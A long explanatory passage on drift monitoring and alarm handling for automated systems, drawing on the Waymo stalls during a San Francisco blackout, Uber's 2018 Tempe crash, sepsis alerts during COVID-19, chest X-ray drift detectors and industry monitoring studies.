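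Waymo cautions that not all these stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary yielding. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Counting every long stop as one at a dark signal gives at most about 23 for every 100 crossings, and the true figure is lower by an unknown amount. The share of crossings at which a car requested confirmation is also unknown, because the count leaves out requests that staff answered within two minutes.

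Outsiders can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these figures either, because a car that eventually drove on may have needed the answer it was waiting for. Waymo points out that only an expert review of each stop could determine whether the help was necessary.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a third car. The city says its records undercount such incidents because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

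### Why simultaneous requests overwhelm remote staff

According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has per car, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Ten people answer requests, and each request takes one minute on average. On an ordinary day, the fleet sends five requests a minute at random times, half of what the staff can handle. The table gives the average wait, using the standard formula for random arrivals and handling times. At 15 requests a minute, the queue keeps growing, so the table instead gives the approximate wait for a request made at the stated time.

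| Requests per minute | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
| 15, after 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 15, after 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15, after 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Above ten requests a minute, the staff fall further behind every minute. At 15 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after an hour. If requests then drop back to five a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. In San Francisco, most incident reports came between 6 PM and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service, which fits this pattern. (The model is crude. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it can also block other cars and cause new ones.)

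This weakness would not show up in data from ordinary days. If cars make requests independently at an average of five a minute, the staff can expect about 50 in ten minutes. The chance of 100 or more, enough to use their full capacity, is below one in a billion. During an outage, the requests are no longer independent, because one event prompts hundreds of cars to make them.

False-alarm rates per input or per car don't show whether requests arrive together. Suppose each of 800 cars makes one unnecessary request on 1% of days. If the days are unrelated, the staff receive about eight such requests a day. If all the cars make their requests on the same day, the rate per car is still 1%, but the staff receive none for months and then 800 in one day.

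The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that when requests exceed the staff's capacity, handling them poorly could create "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage alone would cause. He notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line of ten made its request last, answering the other nine first would free none of them. Staff would have to know which car was blocking which, and that is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, similarly called the episode an "operational management failure", as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

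The surge also slowed the staff answering Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor said he had phoned the company himself to ask it to take the cars off the road, and that it complied.

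### Marking a region as blacked out

Waymo reports two technical remedies. The first is an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which works like a drift monitor on the cars' own requests. If requests in the hypothetical queue jump from five to 15 a minute, CUSUM's delay formula gives a detection delay of about two minutes, with at most one false alarm about every two years. About ten cars would be waiting by then, compared with 275 after 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension in San Francisco. A gradual rise would take longer to detect.

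The second remedy is to mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars' software treats dark signals there as likely. When a signal looks dark, the power may be off or the camera may have missed a light that is on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day and the camera misreads one lit signal in 10,000 as dark. A signal that looks dark is then really dark only half the time, so it is sensible for the car to request confirmation from staff. If 90% of the signals in a marked region are dark, the same camera reading is correct 99.999% of the time, and the request almost always wastes the staff's time.

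This is better than making every car less cautious, because the cars still request confirmation at an isolated dark signal elsewhere. But someone has to remove the mark when the power returns. Otherwise, a car that misreads a red light as dark may treat it as a four-way stop without requesting confirmation. Waymo doesn't explain how it sets or clears the marks.

Knowing which regions have no electricity also addresses only one cause of simultaneous stops, and it wouldn't have helped on 4 July 2026. More than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks that day, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several automated vehicles stalled in travel lanes, despite advance planning and a geofence to manage traffic. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and some removals took three to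 four hours.

### Regulation since the blackout

The CPUC first had to obtain the facts. At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many vehicles had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo disclosed the main figures three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

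Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The article also reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was drafting standards for remote drivers. In April, the DMV adopted rules that expand safety and oversight requirements for all classes of automated vehicle, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports.

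*San Francisco AV Regulations* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July the federal regulator wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. That month, the mayor of San Francisco asked the state to make companies prove that their vehicles can cope with surges in traffic and demand before deploying them at scale. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

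CPUC staff approved Waymo service in more of California in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on outages or remote assistance. The DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones.

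### Changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
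|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

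The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing labels also made her path harder to predict because, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

Estimating movement takes at least two positions. If three successive readings put a person 6.0, 5.6 and 5.2 metres from the car's path, she is approaching by 0.4 metres per reading and will reach it in 13 more. If the label changes at every reading and the earlier positions are lost each time, the system has only one position and predicts that she will stay where she is. The labels switched back and forth like a chattering alarm, but here the harm came from losing the earlier positions.

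A steady label would not have been enough by itself, because when the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, the system assumed the pedestrian was moving along the lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it.

The label "other", meaning an unknown object, is the closest thing in this case to an OOD alarm. The NTSB doesn't describe how the system chose it, so nobody outside Uber can say whether it came from a test for unfamiliar inputs. The system treated unknown objects as stationary and classed them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path, so the label didn't make the car drive more cautiously.

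The car could still have stopped when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its normal braking limits. Braking for any object whose label kept changing would probably have prevented this crash. It would also have caused unnecessary braking for harmless objects, which Uber had already designed another part of the system to avoid.

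### A delay meant to limit false alarms

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay served the same purpose as a confirmation rule, but it began when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. The operator received no alert at that point.

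After the delay, the system would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The delay alone explains less of the outcome than it might seem. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to its limit on how fast braking could build up, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the figure is about 23 mph. The restriction on sudden braking therefore mattered more than the one-second wait in those last moments. (The calculation ignores any lag in the brakes.)

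The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Accounts of the crash sometimes merge these reasons with Uber's worry about false alarms. *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision* quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, which gave Uber's reason for not enabling emergency manoeuvres as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report discusses Uber's limits and Volvo's system separately.

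Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system switched on. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the system brake to reduce the severity of a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the system labelled the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

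Uber also reported that false alarms had not caused more hard braking since the changes. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the new tests used a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Better path prediction may also have prevented some of the false alarms that the delay was meant to catch.

Uber's concern about sudden braking was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Unnecessary hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, though the NTSB doesn't say whether it caused any of these.

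### People as the fallback

Both companies relied on people to handle the cases their software couldn't. In San Francisco, too many requests reached the remote staff at once. In Tempe, the operator had almost nothing to do. She had last taken control 19 minutes before the crash, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until one second before it.

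The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one.

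A design that rarely disturbs operators can leave them less ready to take over when needed. Uber's system could have sounded an alert, without braking, when its labels for the pedestrian began to alternate nearly four seconds before the impact. The threshold for such an alert could be lower than for an emergency stop, but operators will learn to ignore alerts if every plastic bag triggers one.

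## Monitoring in hospitals and companies

Hospital staff can learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients hospitals treated, and this changed how often clinical models raised alerts. Researchers have used records from that period to test drift monitors on real shifts. These records lack a controlled comparison because there is no record of the same months without the pandemic.

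### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. It doesn't check whether its inputs have changed, so it is not a shift monitor. The shift during the pandemic affected the model itself.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with an alert threshold of 6 and at most one alert counted per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, by the number of weeks since each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

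| Weeks since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Five occupied beds would have produced about one alert every two days before the pandemic and one a day once it began.

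Part of the change arose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from only 14% of the 6,634 patients, and the actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't separate these explanations. They add that even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

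The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In effect, the hospital relied on nurses to detect drift, and its fallback was to switch the model off. The pause also stopped any correct alerts, and the study doesn't report what happened to patients who would have triggered them.

A simple test on the alert rate might have found the change sooner. An average hospital in the study had about 420 patients before the pandemic, so its daily alert rate would vary by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. The rise in the first week would have been hard to notice, but the rise in the second week was more than three times the expected noise. This calculation treats patients as independent from day to day, so it somewhat overstates the test's sensitivity. The hospital would still have had to decide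 whether the extra alerts were mistakes.

Sepsis models can burden staff with false alerts even without a shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one. If a shift doubled the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert, the ratio would rise to about 12 to one.

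A hospital that tracked only AUROC could miss a shift that changes how many patients trigger alerts. Suppose a shift adds one point to every patient's risk score. The ranking of patients stays the same, and so does AUROC, but everyone who was less than a point below the threshold now triggers an alert. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that the performance of several clinical risk models looked stable by AUROC, while other measures showed drift.

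### A drift alarm on chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients of Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto, taken between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings, such as signs of pneumonia. One monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers, another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare newer images with older ones.

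For the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, with 30 days between the windows. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

This looks like a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect only harmful shift, but a radiologist would have wanted to know that a new disease had arrived. The stable AUROC is also limited evidence of safety. Software that predates COVID-19 extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, so the AUROC measures how well the classifier found familiar signs, such as cloudy areas in the lungs, and not whether it recognised the new disease. Averaging over all the findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients, scores for individual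 findings moved more than the averages did.

The researchers extended any window with fewer than 500 images until it had enough. Patients stayed away at the start of the pandemic, so the shift itself could delay its detection. Simulations usually leave out this cause of delay.

To create artificial shifts, Kore and colleagues took 4,000 reference images and a new sample of 4,000, then replaced part of the new sample with images from one group of patients. The combined monitor detected the shift when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were over 65. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that a monitor may be less reliable at detecting changes that affect certain groups.

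The monitor detected an increase in men only when at least 40% of the images were replaced with images of men, which would raise their share from, for example, 50% to 70%. With samples of 500 images, it never detected the change. Hospitals already record each patient's sex, and a simple count would easily find this change, because a rise from 50% to 70% is more than six times the expected noise with 500 patients in each sample. A general monitor is useful for detecting changes that nobody thought to count, but it is a poor substitute for counting obvious ones.

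Trillium produced an average of about 4,000 usable images a month over the study period, so a full-sized sample would take a month to collect. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need about ten months.

Kore and colleagues, who did not test retraining, see a drift alarm mainly as a reason to check the model again. One of their arguments is that a hospital's regular reviews can miss a rise in errors when its mix of patients changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the mix of its patients. The review gives an error rate of 9.2%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the review still gives 9.2%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change the sample.

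### Changes that the classifier ignores

A monitor that uses a network's features can respond to changes that don't affect the network's answers. Suppose a classifier has two features and adds them to compute its logit. An image with features 2 and 1 has a logit of 3, and so does an image with features 5 and −2. A monitor on the features could distinguish the two images, but a monitor on the logit could not.

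Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built this situation into real classifiers of chest X-rays. If the last layer computes its outputs as $Wh + b$ from the features $h$, then any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves every output as it was:

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b.$$

Researchers altered the features of 2,000 public X-rays, testing three sizes of change on each of two classifiers. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. The changes were designed to be harmless, so the alarms were right that the features had changed but would have been wrong as warnings of harm.

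Real X-rays might never produce features like these, so the researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them, adding noise and changing the brightness. Typically, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs they studied. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images.

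The researchers then tested whether the size of the change could predict the harm. They measured harm by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true outcomes. The average shift in the predicted probabilities predicted this harm best, with less than half the error of a simple guess based on other kinds of alteration. The feature monitor's signals were no better than that guess. When they measured harm by AUROC instead, a feature signal gave the lowest error and the shift in probabilities did worse than the guess. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor.

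Monitoring a model's outputs can detect shifts that monitoring its features misses. In a follow-up with two newer networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. The output monitor detected all the medium and large shifts, and the feature monitor detected none. The study's main weakness is that both original classifiers performed below the quality limit the researchers had set in advance. The newer networks performed better and gave the same result as the original ones for changes that didn't affect the outputs. All the shifts were artificial, so the alarm rates don't indicate how often a monitor would raise an alarm in a hospital.

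### Retraining after an alarm

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested a monitor that triggers retraining. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, a model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, mainly from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. The monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs, so it didn't require data on which patients had died.

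The monitor detected some known changes in hospital practice but missed others. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how many tests it ran for two blood markers, D-dimer and BNP, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to find heart damage. It raised no alarm when all the pandemic data were taken together, but a 14-day moving window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, that the longer comparison had averaged out.

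Subasri and colleagues report that the detected shifts lowered at least one measure of performance. After the change in BNP testing, for example, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some large falls could be due to chance, though, because there were so many diagnoses and age groups. When the researchers applied a model trained at community hospitals to younger patients at academic hospitals, AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. Whether an alarm on that shift counts as false therefore depends on which measure is used.

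To test retraining, the researchers replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 as if the model were in use. Retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version updated every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a drift test on 1,000 hospital stays at the 1% significance level. The amount of data and the length of training also mattered, and longer training made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

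The reported benefit is hard to believe. Subasri and colleagues state that updating the model raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUROC of at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Elsewhere in the study, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for different groups of diagnoses. The paper doesn't explain the 0.44 figure, which may be a misprint. In the hospital test of D3M, the disagreement monitor, a similar model's performance hardly declined over these years. The Toronto replay is therefore some evidence that retraining helped, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much.

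The two Toronto-area studies are also less independent than they appear. Kore, Subasri and Dolatabadi co-wrote both, and both studies used the same monitoring software and included data from Trillium's hospitals. Neither study ran a monitor while doctors were using the model, so neither measured how alarms affect patient care.

### A change in the records

A shift can come from how staff record patients rather than from the patients themselves. In 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10, which had about 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied the effect of this switch on models that predicted deaths at a Boston hospital, using records of more than 40,000 patients from 2008 to 2019.

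Researchers trained models on each year's data and tested every model on all 12 years. They also measured, without using any model, how much the data differed from year to year. The data fell into two groups, before and after the new codes were introduced, and this split was associated with worse performance. The difference between the groups remained even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories to reduce it.

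The association is reported as statistically significant, but the test treats the 12 years as independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so a better test is how often two unrelated series that each change once would change at the same time. A 12-year series has 11 possible change points, so this would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The anonymised dates can also be wrong by a year, which makes the timing less certain. The new codes are still a plausible cause, but one change at one hospital is limited evidence that a drift monitor can predict when a model will fail.

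A hospital knows in advance when it will change its codes or laboratory tests, so its staff could check the model that day without waiting for a monitor to detect the change.

### What engineers record

Companies also struggle with information scattered across teams. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people, most of them data scientists or engineers, at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group met for about an hour, described incidents with its own models and explained how it had found their causes. The researchers then listed the information that each team recorded systematically.

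| Information recorded | Groups, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs the model receives | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Categories for dividing the data, such as type of device | 3 |
| Rules for valid inputs, such as a range for age | 2 |
| A map of how data pass from one table to another | 2 |

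Most teams could therefore see that inputs or predictions had changed. Far fewer recorded information that would help them find out why, and the list has no entry for outside events such as sales campaigns. Four of the seven groups were at what the researchers call an early stage, in which teams rely mainly on manual work and rarely act on what they track.

Outcomes also don't reliably show how well a model is working. One participant said of an improved model, "It's hard to see that back in online metrics". Other changes in the company and the market happen at the same time, and the effect of one model is small. Acting on a model's output can also hide the outcome. If a bank blocks a payment that its model flagged, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Similarly, a patient given antibiotics because of a sepsis alert may recover whether or not the alert was right.

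According to the study's introduction, which draws on earlier research, real failures are inherently difficult to tell apart from harmless changes. Neither the source of a change nor its size shows whether anyone needs to act.

The focus groups are good evidence of the kinds of problems engineers meet, but not of how common those problems are. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, their own contacts and online communities for machine-learning operations, so the participants were probably more interested in monitoring than most engineers. A team may also record something that nobody mentioned in the session.

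### Alert fatigue and domain context

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring that uses information from outside the model. They list alert fatigue, in which engineers get so many alerts that they stop responding, as one of three main problems that practitioners report. The evidence comes from interviews and case studies, which describe engineers' experiences but don't measure how many of their alerts were false.

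Their description of how engineers choose thresholds suggests that one cause is ignoring sample size. Engineers often write rules from personal judgement, such as raising an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. If 5% of a company's users have premium accounts, this rule allows a change of half a percentage point. With 1,000 users a day, chance alone would trigger an alert on nearly half of all days. With 100,000 users, it would almost never do so. The population stability index's fixed cut-offs also ignore sample size.

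Better statistics would remove these alerts, but not the ones that come from real and harmless changes. In an example from the review, visits by younger users to a website suddenly drop, and a drift monitor raises an alarm. The model that uses this information predicts which customers will leave. There are three possible explanations:

- The company is running a campaign aimed at older customers, so the engineers can wait.
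- A competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, so the engineers need to retrain the model.
- Someone changed the format of a table and the model is receiving outdated data, so the engineers need to repair the pipeline.

The drift test gives the same result in all three cases. Engineers can tell them apart by checking the marketing calendar, the error logs and the time of the last data update. Retraining in the third case would make things worse, because the model would learn from corrupted data.

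Suppose that, of 100 such alarms, 70 come from campaigns, 20 from faults and 10 from real changes in behaviour. If the calendar accounts for 60 of the campaign alarms and the logs account for 18 of the fault alarms, 22 remain to investigate. Ten of those, or almost half, are real changes in behaviour, compared with a tenth of the original alarms.

If engineers attach the calendar to each alarm as a likely explanation, a person can still notice when a drop is too large for the campaign to have caused. If they instead silence the monitor during campaigns, and campaigns run on a fifth of all days, about a fifth of faults will begin while it is silenced. Engineers also have to keep the context up to date. According to the review, they often record the reasons for their rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so the next team may not know why a rule exists or when to remove it.

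Few studies have measured whether monitoring works in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed another 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly from practitioners and vendors. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the tools automate the detection and reporting of problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them. A tool can therefore produce alarms much faster than a team can handle them. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where Naveed and colleagues found mainly non-academic sources and claims by vendors.
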